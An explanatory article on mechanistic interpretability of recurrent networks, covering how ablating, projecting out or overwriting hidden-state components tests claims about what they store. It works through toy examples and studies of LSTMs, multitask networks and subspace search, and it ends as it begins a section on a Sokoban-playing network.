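# Testing explanations of recurrent networks by ablating or editing their hidden state

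## What a recurrent network carries forward, and what an explanation of it predicts

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and passes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. An early input can affect a late output only through this vector. Engineers have built such networks for speech, music and text, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training sets the weights but does not reveal how they produce the network's outputs, so researchers propose explanations of what the hidden state stores and how it changes. To test an explanation, they deliberately change a state or a weight, which is called an intervention, then let the network continue running and compare the outcome with what the explanation predicts. An ablation is an intervention that removes the information in a component, for instance by setting it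 to zero.

The plain form of the network updates its state and produces its output by two rules:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad y_t = V h_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$, and each of its entries is a unit. The input is $x_t$. The recurrent weights $W$ carry the previous state forward, the weights $U$ bring in the input, and $b$ is a constant. The function $f$ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The matrix $V$ is the readout.

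### Three steps by hand

A good small specimen comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center. In a sixteen-unit network trained to find the second-largest number in a sequence, ARC's researchers found two units that take almost nothing from the other fourteen. Call them A and B. After rescaling and rounding, their updates are

$$A_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{t-1} + B_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - A_{t-1} - B_{t-1}).$$

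Suppose the readout simply adds the two, and feed in 3, 5 and 1.

| Step | Input | A | B | Output (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At step 2, A becomes 0 + 3 and B becomes 5 − 3. At step 3, B would be 1 − 5, but ReLU sets it to zero. The output is the largest number so far. A holds the maximum from one step earlier, and B holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds that maximum.

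A plain network has to recompute every stored value at every step, and A keeps its 5 only because its weight to itself is 1. Gated networks have components that control what is kept. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) compares the two main kinds. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a separate memory cell, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde c_t$, where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. A third gate controls how much of the cell's content is passed to $h_t$. An LSTM therefore carries two vectors forward, and editing $h_t$ alone leaves the cell's contents in place. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell and uses a gate $z_t$ to blend old and new content directly: $h_t = (1-z_t)h_{t-1} + z_t \tilde h_t$.

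State-space models drop $f$ from the state update. In the selective kind that *Mamba* (2023) introduced, $h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$. The preprint *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) writes each entry of the decay $\bar A_t$ as $\exp(\Delta_t a)$, where $a$ is a fixed negative number and the model computes the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token. With $a = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the stored value and a step size of 3 keeps 5%, which is why another preprint, *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), describes a large step as nearly a reset. For any given input, the update is linear in the state. This permits parallel training, as *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) notes of Mamba-2. It also means that an edit to one layer's state fades by exactly these decay factors,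 as long as the layer's inputs stay the same.

### The geometry of the state

A trajectory is the sequence of hidden states on one input; in the table it runs (0, 0), (0, 3), (3, 2), (5, 0).

A subspace is a set of directions in the hidden state that need not line up with single units. Both update rules above use A and B only through their sum, so the states (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0) all lead to the same next state. The network keeps its maximum along the direction (1, 1), and a shift along (1, −1) does not affect the next state. Trained networks often use few directions. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain networks to judge whether reviews were positive. In the LSTM they used as a worked example, two or three directions accounted for about 90%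 of the variance in the state.

A fixed point is a state that the update maps to itself while the input stays constant. For example, if the input stays at 0, (5, 0) maps to (5, 0). An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which nearby trajectories return. The one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. If it starts at 0.1, it moves through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 towards 0.96, so 0.96 is an attractor and 0 is not. Such a network can remember one bit. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained a thousand-unit network to remember three bits and found eight attractors, one for each combination of bits. They located fixed points by searching numerically for states that the network's update leaves unchanged or nearly unchanged.

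In the running-maximum pair, every state (s, 0) is a fixed point under zero input, and the network reaches this line from any other state in one step. The whole line is therefore an attractor, and a position along it can store a continuous quantity.

The Jacobian is the matrix that turns a small change in the state at one step into the resulting change at the next. For the one-unit network it is just a slope: 2 at the fixed point 0, where a nudge of 0.01 doubles, and 0.17 at 0.96, where the same nudge shrinks to less than 0.002. For the pair at (5, 0) with zero input it is

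$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix leaves a nudge of (0.1, 0) unchanged, so that nudge lasts, but it maps a nudge of (−0.1, 0.1) to zero. The matrix scales these two directions without turning them, and the scaling factors, 1 and 0, are their eigenvalues. A direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a memory of roughly $|1/\log|\lambda||$ steps, which is nine or ten steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9. In the review-reading LSTM, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found one direction with a memory of about 1,000 words, while the average review was about 175 words long.

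The Jacobian describes only small changes. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that this linear approximation is qualitatively right near a fixed point if no eigenvalue has size exactly 1. An ideal line attractor, which can hold a memory, has such an eigenvalue, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) acknowledges this problem and reports that it has caused little trouble in practice. Researchers keep using this vocabulary partly because it applies across networks. The review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) recounts that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points.

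### What a claim about one unit commits to

The claim "unit A stores the running maximum" looks good on inspection, because at the end of a sequence of ten random numbers, A matches the running maximum about nine times in ten. It fails to match only when the last number is a new maximum, which happens in one sequence in ten.

Anyone who makes the claim owes three predictions, though. Erase A, and the network should lose everything it has read and output the largest of the later inputs. Overwrite A with 7, and it should carry on as if it had read a 7. Change B, and the maximum should survive. Here is what happens if the intervention comes after step 2, when the state is (3, 2), and the network then reads its third input, 1:

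| Intervention after step 2 | Output at step 3 if A stores the maximum | Output at step 3 if A + B stores it | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Set B to 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The claim about A fails all three tests and the claim about the sum passes them. But the results depend on the time step and the replacement value as well as on the unit. If the researcher had waited until after step 3, when B is zero, erasing or overwriting A would have matched the wrong claim's predictions. Only a change to B would have exposed the mistake, such as raising it to 2, which lifts the next output to 7.

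Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If erasing a component damages the network's performance, the component is causally relevant, but several accounts of its role fit the same damage. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to name the operation a component supposedly performs and derive from it where and when an effect should appear, and what should stay unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, formalize this demand. They treat an explanation as a second, simpler causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. The explanation is faithful to the extent that intervening on those parts has the same effects as the matching interventions in the simpler model.

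Explanations in terms of attractors can be just as explicit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew four predictions from the idea that their networks add up sentiment along a line. First, the fixed points should form a roughly one-dimensional curve aligned with the readout. Second, without input, the state should settle quickly on the nearest fixed point and stay there. Third, positive and negative words should push the state in separable ways. Fourth, the recurrent dynamics should accumulate those pushes along the curve. To check the second prediction, they started networks from states that had occurred on test reviews and gave them no input. The states mostly stopped moving within a few steps. All four predictions concern the intact network, so confirming them does not show whether the network would fail without the line.

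Erasing a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Overwriting a component tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that supplying it alone produces the behaviour. After step 3, A is necessary because erasing it removes the 5. After step 1, when the state is (0, 3), erasing A has no effect and B is necessary instead. If 5 is written into A in a network that has read nothing, the network's later outputs match those of a network that has read a 5. Writing 5 into B works equally well, so a successful overwrite cannot show that a component is the only place the maximum is stored.

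The preprint *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this complaint about patching, the practice of copying a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another. Researchers see the output change and call the component "the mechanism", although the experiment establishes neither necessity nor uniqueness. (The preprint calls an intervention "sufficient" if it shifts the output on average, which is a weaker sense than the one above.) It treats necessity as a claim about a specific input, that the output would have been different without the component. Researchers can test this by rerunning a deterministic network on that input, but they must first decide what to hold fixed, including, in a recurrent network, whether later steps may rebuild the erased value.

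### Decodable information and used information

Much work on hidden states uses probes instead of interventions. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict some variable from the state. For example, a probe on A and B can predict perfectly whether the latest input set a new maximum, since B is above zero exactly when it did. But that fact has no effect on the pair's next state or summed output. The probe classifies the states (3, 2) and (5, 0) differently, even though the pair behaves identically from then on. In ARC's full network, the difference does matter because another unit takes input from A but not B. A probe on the state can't show whether the network uses the information, because that depends on the computation downstream.

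Real recurrent networks also carry information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sentence in both directions, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, they kept only training sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes on one such design still predicted tense with 78% accuracy, compared with 80% for networks trained on an ordinary sample of the same size and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors, since it fell to about 63% in both groups when the vectors were trained from scratch. The rules used to sort sentences by tense were also imperfect, agreeing with the standard labels only 89% of the time. A synthetic version of the experiment avoids both problems. The task was to compare the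 first letters of two strings, and a stray "c" appeared at random in half the strings. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance.

The hidden state can also contain information that the network's own answer doesn't reflect. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examined a bidirectional LSTM that had to restore missing suffixes in Basque. On words where the network got the suffix wrong, a probe could recover grammatical number with 74.7% accuracy. The probe had two hidden layers, so it may have computed some of what the network had failed to compute. A toy case in the preprint *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) avoids this problem. Let the state equal a binary label Z, and let the scores for the answers "zero" and "one" be 0 and Z − 2. Z can be read exactly from the second score, but that score is always negative, so the network always answers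 "zero".

A more direct test is to remove the information and measure how behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this in BERT, which is a transformer rather than a recurrent network. Probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 83–85% accuracy, but deleting the directions they relied on slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2–94.3%. When BERT had to predict masked words, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by about one point. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not detectably correlate with how much removal reduced performance. A probe is still modestly useful as a first filter because, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) puts it, extractability is necessary for use but not sufficient.

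### One edit feeds every later step

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so it updates an edited state by the same rule it would have applied to the original. To a first approximation, an edit $\delta$ at step $t$ becomes $J_{t+k} \cdots J_{t+1}\,\delta$ after $k$ more steps, where each $J$ is the Jacobian of the update at that point of the trajectory. The edit may vanish, persist or grow. If A holds 5 and someone overwrites it with 7, the 7 stays until a larger input arrives, however many steps that takes.

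*Under the Hood* (2018) applied this to an LSTM language model choosing between singular and plural verbs. The researchers found the point in a sentence where information about the subject's number often became corrupted, used a trained probe to adjust the hidden activations slightly there, and let the model process the rest of the sentence. The share of sentences in which it preferred the correct verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. The effect of this single edit lasted until the verb, which is better evidence that the model uses the number information than any accuracy score for the probe.

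In Geiger and colleagues' terms, overwriting A after step 2 is a hard intervention because it fixes one variable at one value. Editing a recurrent weight is a soft intervention because it replaces the rule for computing a variable, in this case at every step. If A's weight to itself is lowered from 1 to 0.9 and there is no further input, a stored 5 becomes 4.5 after one step, 4.05 after two, and about 0.6 after twenty.

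## Removing units or directions from the hidden state

The erasure in the running-maximum example set unit A to zero after step 2. This involved three choices: what to remove, what to replace it with, and when. An ablation's result is hard to interpret unless the researcher states all three.

### What to remove

The simplest target is a single unit. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied single neurons in LSTMs that were trained only as language models but could match a verb to a distant subject. They found that two "number units" handle most of the long-distance information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Other units track sentence structure and partly control the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes these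 other units as controlling when the number units store and release a number. The activity of one such "syntax unit" followed the link between the main subject and its verb across many sentence constructions.

Ablating a unit is hard to interpret when other units depend on it. Clearing a syntax unit could ruin subject-verb agreement even though the unit doesn't store number, because the number units would then store or release that information at the wrong moment.

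A researcher can also remove a group of units, sometimes choosing the group by anatomy before seeing any results. The preprint *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (October 2026) used networks wired like the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. The trained networks could hold a heading for 40 steps with an error of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. They used a ring attractor, a closed loop of stable states with one position for each heading. The researchers then silenced one cell type, the Δ7 neurons, without retraining. The error grew in all 31 networks tested, and 26 no longer met the preregistered criteria for a ring attractor.

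The Δ7 neurons are therefore necessary in most of these networks, but it is less clear whether they are special. The preprint calls the attractors "knife-edge" because a stored heading persists without fading or drifting only while one multiplier of the Jacobian stays very close to 1 (it ranged from 0.991 to 1.044). A system this finely balanced might fail after many different lesions, so such experiments also need matched controls, which a later section covers.

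When a network stores a quantity across several units, the target is a direction. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 along that direction. The ablated state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the state extends along $v$, and the formula subtracts that much, an operation called projection. Setting one unit to zero is the special case in which $v$ points along that unit's axis.

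The running-maximum pair stores its maximum as the sum of its two units, so the direction to remove is $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. At the state (3, 2), the formula subtracts (2.5, 2.5) and leaves (0.5, −0.5). The units now sum to zero, so the pair has lost its maximum, and it outputs 1 when the next input is 1. Removing $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead leaves (2.5, 2.5), which still sums to 5, and the next output is also 5. Projection thus clearly separates loss of the maximum from survival, whereas clearing unit A alone gave an output of 2, which fitted neither. However, removing $v$ gives unit B a value of −0.5, which a ReLU unit can never produce. A later section covers the problems that such off-distribution states cause.

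To remove a subspace, a researcher applies the formula once for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it. The result can depend on how many directions the researcher removes. The preprint *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested transformers that send their activations through the same layers several times. In a model called Ouro, removing one direction associated with a concept during the second loop left all the correct answers correct, and later loops recomputed the missing content. Removing ten directions at the same place made some correct answers wrong. These models were transformers, but an ordinary recurrent network also has later steps in which it could rebuild what was removed, so if removing a single direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

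### What to put in its place

The most familiar way to ablate a component is to set it to zero, as Lakretz and colleagues did. Other researchers replace it with its average or with its value on another input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed using the constant that harms performance least. Suppose a unit has the value 2 on two-thirds of inputs and 11 on the rest, and the output equals the unit's value. The average distance between the ablated output and the original is 5 if we replace the unit with zero, 4 if we use its average or its value on a randomly chosen input, and 3 if we use the best constant, which is 2.

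| Replacement | Question | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the unit falls silent? | 5 |
| The mean, 5 | What happens if the rest of the network receives an average value? | 4 |
| The value from a random input (resampling) | What happens if the unit has a realistic value that belongs to another input? | 4 |
| The best constant, 2 (optimal ablation) | How well can the network perform without information from this unit? | 3 |

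None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so each removes all the information the unit had about it. Yet the errors range from 3 to 5. Li and Janson explain such gaps by separating two kinds of harm. "Deletion" is the loss of the information. "Spoofing" is the damage done by the replacement value itself. That value can make the network treat the input as a different one, or it can contradict the rest of the network's activity and produce a combination that training didn't prepare the network for. In the example, deletion accounts for an error of 3, and replacing the unit's value with zero adds 2 more through spoofing.

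Li and Janson justify using the best constant by comparing it with random replacements. Let $L(a)$ be the average loss when the component always has the value $a$, and let $a^*$ be the value that minimizes it. If a random replacement is independent of the input, its expected loss is the average of $L(a)$ over the values it takes, which can't be lower than $L(a^*)$. So no replacement that ignores the input has a lower expected loss than $a^*$, and any excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. They measure loss against the intact model's outputs rather than the correct answers, so a component that helps produce the model's mistakes also counts as important.

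They compared ablation methods on GPT-2, a transformer, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. If recurrent networks behave similarly, most of the apparent importance of a zeroed unit could come from the choice of zero as its replacement value.

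Recurrence can make mean ablation and resampling disagree about how much a unit matters. Suppose the one-unit memory $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ settles equally often at 0.96 and −0.96. Its mean is 0, which is also a fixed point, so without noise or input, mean ablation leaves the unit in a state that represents neither memory. Resampling places it at one of the two attractors, where it holds a stable memory that is wrong half the time. A downstream unit might respond very differently to a missing memory and a wrong one.

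Ablation methods can also disagree about units that track time. A unit that counts steps holds 7 after step 7 on every input. Replacing that value with the unit's value at step 7 on another input, or with its mean at that step, changes nothing, but replacing it with zero resets the count. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the same problem in transformers, where a component can carry information about position that doesn't vary between inputs. Whether that component belongs in the explanation depends on whether tracking position is part of the task. The paper concludes that nobody can define the best circuit for a task without first specifying the ablation.

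The result of optimal ablation also depends on how the constant is fitted. A separate constant for each step preserves the unit's information about which step the network is on, while a single constant for all steps removes it. The constant is also fitted to one set of inputs, and a unit that looks dispensable on those inputs may matter on others. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because every possible value of a component may convey something to the rest of the model. Optimal ablation is still a useful check on large effects. If zeroing a unit badly hurts performance and a well-chosen constant restores most of it, the network needed a suitable value there but made little use of the information the unit carried.

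### When to remove it

A feedforward network computes each component once per input, but a recurrent network updates the same unit at every step. For example, a unit that sums its inputs, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, might receive the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1.

| When the researcher clears the unit | Value left after each step | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Once, after step 2 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
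| Before every update | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| After every update | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Researchers can ablate the same unit with the same replacement value in three ways that differ only in timing. Clearing the unit once erases what it has stored so far, but it can then start storing again. Clearing it before every update removes its memory but still lets it pass on the current input. Clearing it after every update stops it from passing on anything. If performance collapses only in the last case, the network may need the unit to pass on the current input but not to remember earlier inputs. The same distinction matters when researchers clear a channel's memory in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

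A single-step ablation can show when information arrives. Clearing the summing unit after step 1, 2, 3 or 4 gives final values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each one-step delay removes one more input from the total. But a single clearing can miss a memory that other units restore a step later. A windowed ablation holds the component at its replacement value over a run of steps, which prevents other units from restoring it during those steps. Continuous ablation prevents this throughout but doesn't show when information arrives.

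Removing a direction in a single window can account for the whole effect of removing it in every window. In Huginn, another of the looped transformers, removing one direction in only the last window left 17 of 28 correct answers intact, the same number as removing it in every window.

Researchers can also remove part of the input without editing the state. The preprint *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) describes a recurrent classifier that received only the early part or only the late part of each sequence, with zeros for the rest. As training went on, the classifier relied less on the early steps and more on the late ones. For the summing unit, blanking the first two inputs and clearing the state after step 2 both leave a total of 2. In most networks the two methods have different effects, because the hidden state can keep changing while the input is zero. Blanking the early input shows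 how well the network does without it. Clearing the state midway also erases anything else the network had stored, such as a count of the steps so far.

### Circuits that change from step to step

Windowed ablations show when a unit matters, but not which other units it affects at that moment. Researchers measure those effects with the Jacobian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how strongly unit $j$ affects unit $i$. These entries describe the network's effective connectivity, which can change at every step even though the weights are fixed.

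The running-maximum pair shows how. On the inputs 3, 5 and 1, its Jacobians at steps 2 and 3 are

$$J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At step 2 a new maximum arrives and both units affect the next value of B. At step 3 the input is small, ReLU holds B at zero, and the connection to B disappears. A single map of the connections would hide this change. The preprint *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which deals with models of a simulated zebrafish, uses a single map, made by setting the external inputs to zero and averaging the Jacobian over eleven probe states. A unit in a saturated region has almost no slope, so it would look disconnected if the researcher checked only there. Averaging avoids this problem, but it can't show which connections are active at a given moment of a task.

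*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a framework from 2026, combines windowed ablations, which find the neurons a task depends on and when it depends on them, with linearization along the network's actual trajectory, which estimates how those neurons affect one another as the computation unfolds. Each method makes up for a weakness of the other. At step 3 of the example, A and B have no influence on the next value of B according to the Jacobian, yet clearing both raises that value from 0 to 1, because the change is large enough to push B past its ReLU threshold. An ablation detects that effect but doesn't show how it spreads.

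The framework's first tests used synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, so proposed circuits could be checked against the correct ones. It recovered the operative circuits with high precision and was more robust than methods that select neurons by correlation. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, a 2025 abstract on the same combination of methods, describes two such tasks. In one, a ring attractor's bump of activity could stay still, travel or jump. In the other, the network had to infer the hidden state of a process that switches between states at random. The circuits found for this second task matched the whole network's decoding performance and stayed robust under noise.

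The 2025 work also studied networks in which each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory, as in the brain. The networks had to remember a value, switch it when signaled, and account for context. Recurrent excitation dominated the circuits that held the memory, and inhibitory neurons became involved during transitions. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reorganized, which an analysis that averaged over time would have missed.

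The 2026 framework's main application was to anatomically constrained networks trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. The analysis showed that VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cell, take part in processing unexpected stimuli, and that some causal contributions occur only at particular times. Further experiments suggested that the intrinsic timing of VIP activity drives the formation of prediction errors, which signal a difference between expected and actual input. There is no known circuit to compare these results with. The ablations are evidence about the trained networks, and extending the conclusions to real VIP neurons requires assuming that cortex solves the problem in the same way.

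### Double dissociation in multitask networks

A network that performs several tasks allows a stricter test. If removing a component harms one task and spares another, the harmed task may simply be more fragile. Fragility alone can't explain a double dissociation, in which removing a second component has the opposite effect.

Yang and colleagues (2019) brought this approach to recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks. For each unit they measured how much its activity varied during one task compared with another. The measure, fractional task variance, is

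$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A - \mathrm{Var}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_A + \mathrm{Var}_B},$$

which is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for a unit that varies only in task B. In some networks the units formed distinct clusters, and lesions of those clusters had selective effects. Networks built with tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1, lacked the clusters, and Yang and colleagues concluded that they had no modular structure.

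Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, linked lesions of unit clusters to the dynamics they disrupt. A motif is a piece of dynamics, such as an attractor, that several tasks reuse. Lesioning one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. That cluster's motif rotates the stored answer from directions that don't affect the output into directions that do. The lesion markedly altered the fixed points and trajectories during the response period, when the rotation is required, but not during the stimulus period. This is more informative than a drop in accuracy because it shows that the damage occurs when the motif is supposed to act.

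The 2023 study *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* tested whether clusters of neurons were sufficient as well as necessary for tasks. The researchers lesioned a cluster by setting all its outgoing weights to zero, including those to the readout. In a plain recurrent network, this is equivalent to setting the cluster's hidden state to zero after every update. To test sufficiency, they left only one cluster active. A cluster's role in the same task could differ considerably depending on which of two input channels carried the stimulus.

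All these lesions remove whole units, and in tanh networks most units take part in many tasks. Driscoll and colleagues had suggested that such networks still contain functional structure that isn't aligned with individual units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla looked for this structure in their October 2026 preprint, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained networks of 256 units on eleven of the tasks from Yang and colleagues, some with tanh and some with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Every network exceeded 95% accuracy on all eleven tasks. They mainly compared "Anti", in which the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with "DM1", in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli.

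Fractional task variance showed the same contrast between the networks as before. In the softplus network, 74% of units were specialized for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network, where most units varied about equally in both.

Saha and colleagues then looked for subspaces by transforming the state into new coordinates, $z = Qh$, and dividing these into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual for everything else. The matrix $Q$ comes from one of three families. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units. An orthogonal matrix rotates the state, so each block is a set of directions perpendicular to those in the other blocks. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the state, and the researchers limit how severely.

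A two-unit example shows why skewing can help. Suppose a network stores two quantities, $p$ and $q$, as the state $(p+q,\ q)$, and later recovers $p$ by subtracting the second unit from the first. If $p = 2$ and $q = 3$, the state is (5, 3). Setting the second unit to zero to remove $q$ gives (5, 0), so the network recovers $p$ as 5 instead of 2. No rotation can separate the two quantities, because $p$ shifts the state along (1, 0) and $q$ shifts it along (1, 1), and these directions aren't perpendicular. A skewed coordinate system with axes along these directions represents the state as (2, 3). Setting the second coordinate to zero and transforming back gives (2, 0), which removes $q$ and leaves $p$ at 2.

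To learn $Q$, the researchers attach a linear readout to each block and train it together with $Q$ to produce the correct outputs for that block's task. The training therefore optimizes each block to be sufficient for its task. It starts from the ranking of units by fractional task variance and runs for 2,000 passes. The general linear version starts from an already trained rotation.

The test is a continuous ablation. At every step, the researchers transform the hidden state, set one block to zero, transform back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. They repeat this on 500 held-out trials per task and score the result with a double dissociation index:

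$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\bigl(\min(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}),\ 0\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation should harm, and $\Delta^{\mathrm{col}}$ is the collateral drop on the task that it should spare. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops.

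| How the blocks are chosen | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a search for a better assignment of units reached only 0.08. Ranked units scored 0.00 because removing them caused more collateral damage than selective damage, and the formula turns every negative value into zero.

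In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicating which of the two to judge. The intact networks scored about 87% on both judgements.

| Removed at every step | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

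The average intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the average side effects are 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is a strong dissociation here because each judgement has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and reducing both tasks to guessing without any side effects would give only 0.37. Comparing the index directly with the 0.47 from a task with many possible responses would therefore be misleading.

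Results from the same networks suggest that removing a single direction can leave a necessary computation intact. For each variable, Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the one axis in the hidden state that best predicted it. The axes for motion and colour accounted for about 77% and 76% of the variance, yet removing any single axis by $h - (h \cdot v)v$ at every step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. They conclude that the necessary computation occupies more dimensions. Consistent with this, the index for the linear subspaces rose until each had about 15 to 20 dimensions. Removing the context axis also had almost no effect, even though it predicted the context nearly perfectly and the network needs the context to choose the right judgement. The reason may be simpler in that case, because the context signal is part of the input at every step and the network receives it again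 after each removal.

### What the search does to the evidence

Before training a network, the fly-compass researchers could specify which neurons they would silence. But Saha and colleagues found their subspaces by optimization, and a general matrix for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable entries. With that much freedom, a search might produce a dissociation that is due more to the search than to the network.

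The training objective guards against this because it rewards blocks that are sufficient for their tasks and never rewards the damage caused by removing them. A block could contain everything needed for Anti while the network relied on a second copy elsewhere, so ablating the block could have had no effect.

The choice of which version to keep is less independent, because every 100 passes the procedure calculates a proxy for the index from the selective drops in accuracy and saves the version with the best value. The linear scores in the table, 0.70 and 0.47, also match the highest values across all the subspace sizes and limits on skewing that the researchers tried. Held-out trials show that such a score doesn't depend on particular trials, but they don't correct for picking the best of many candidates. The figures are best read as what a search can achieve in these networks, and a randomly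 chosen setting would probably score lower.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In one, they replaced each learned matrix in the motion and colour networks with 100 random ones that had the same amount of stretching but a different orientation. The average index fell from 0.26 to 0.0009. This rules out stretching as the cause, but it is a weak test, because randomly chosen directions are unlikely to isolate a task. A stronger control repeated the whole search with shuffled targets, which kept the optimization but removed the relation it could exploit, and gave an index of 0.010.

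The most useful control uses real tasks that share a computation. DM1 overlaps with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with another that requires the network to ignore one of two input channels. Even with the best setting for each pair, the index never exceeded 0.052 in either kind of network. The method can therefore give a negative result on a trained network with proper targets. The comparison within the tanh network supports the same conclusion, since the search over groups of units also used optimization but reached only 0.08, against 0.37 for rotations. This comparison is not conclusive on its own, because rotations have more freedom than permutations.

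Together these results make it unlikely that the separation between Anti and DM1 is an artifact of the optimization. They support the claim that some subspaces can be removed to disable mostly one task, but they do not show that the network computes each task inside its own subspace. Removing the residual lowered the motion and colour networks' performance by about 15 points on both judgements, so each task also depends on something outside the block that the search assigned to it.

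A stronger test would separate finding a subspace from predicting what it does. The researchers could fit the Anti and DM1 subspaces, freeze them, and write down which of the other nine tasks each removal should harm before testing those tasks. Because the subspaces would be fitted without those results, the results could contradict a wrong account of what a subspace does.

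## Removing and rewriting plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. This is why researchers use the game to study planning. They have run unusually detailed intervention experiments on a recurrent network trained to play it.

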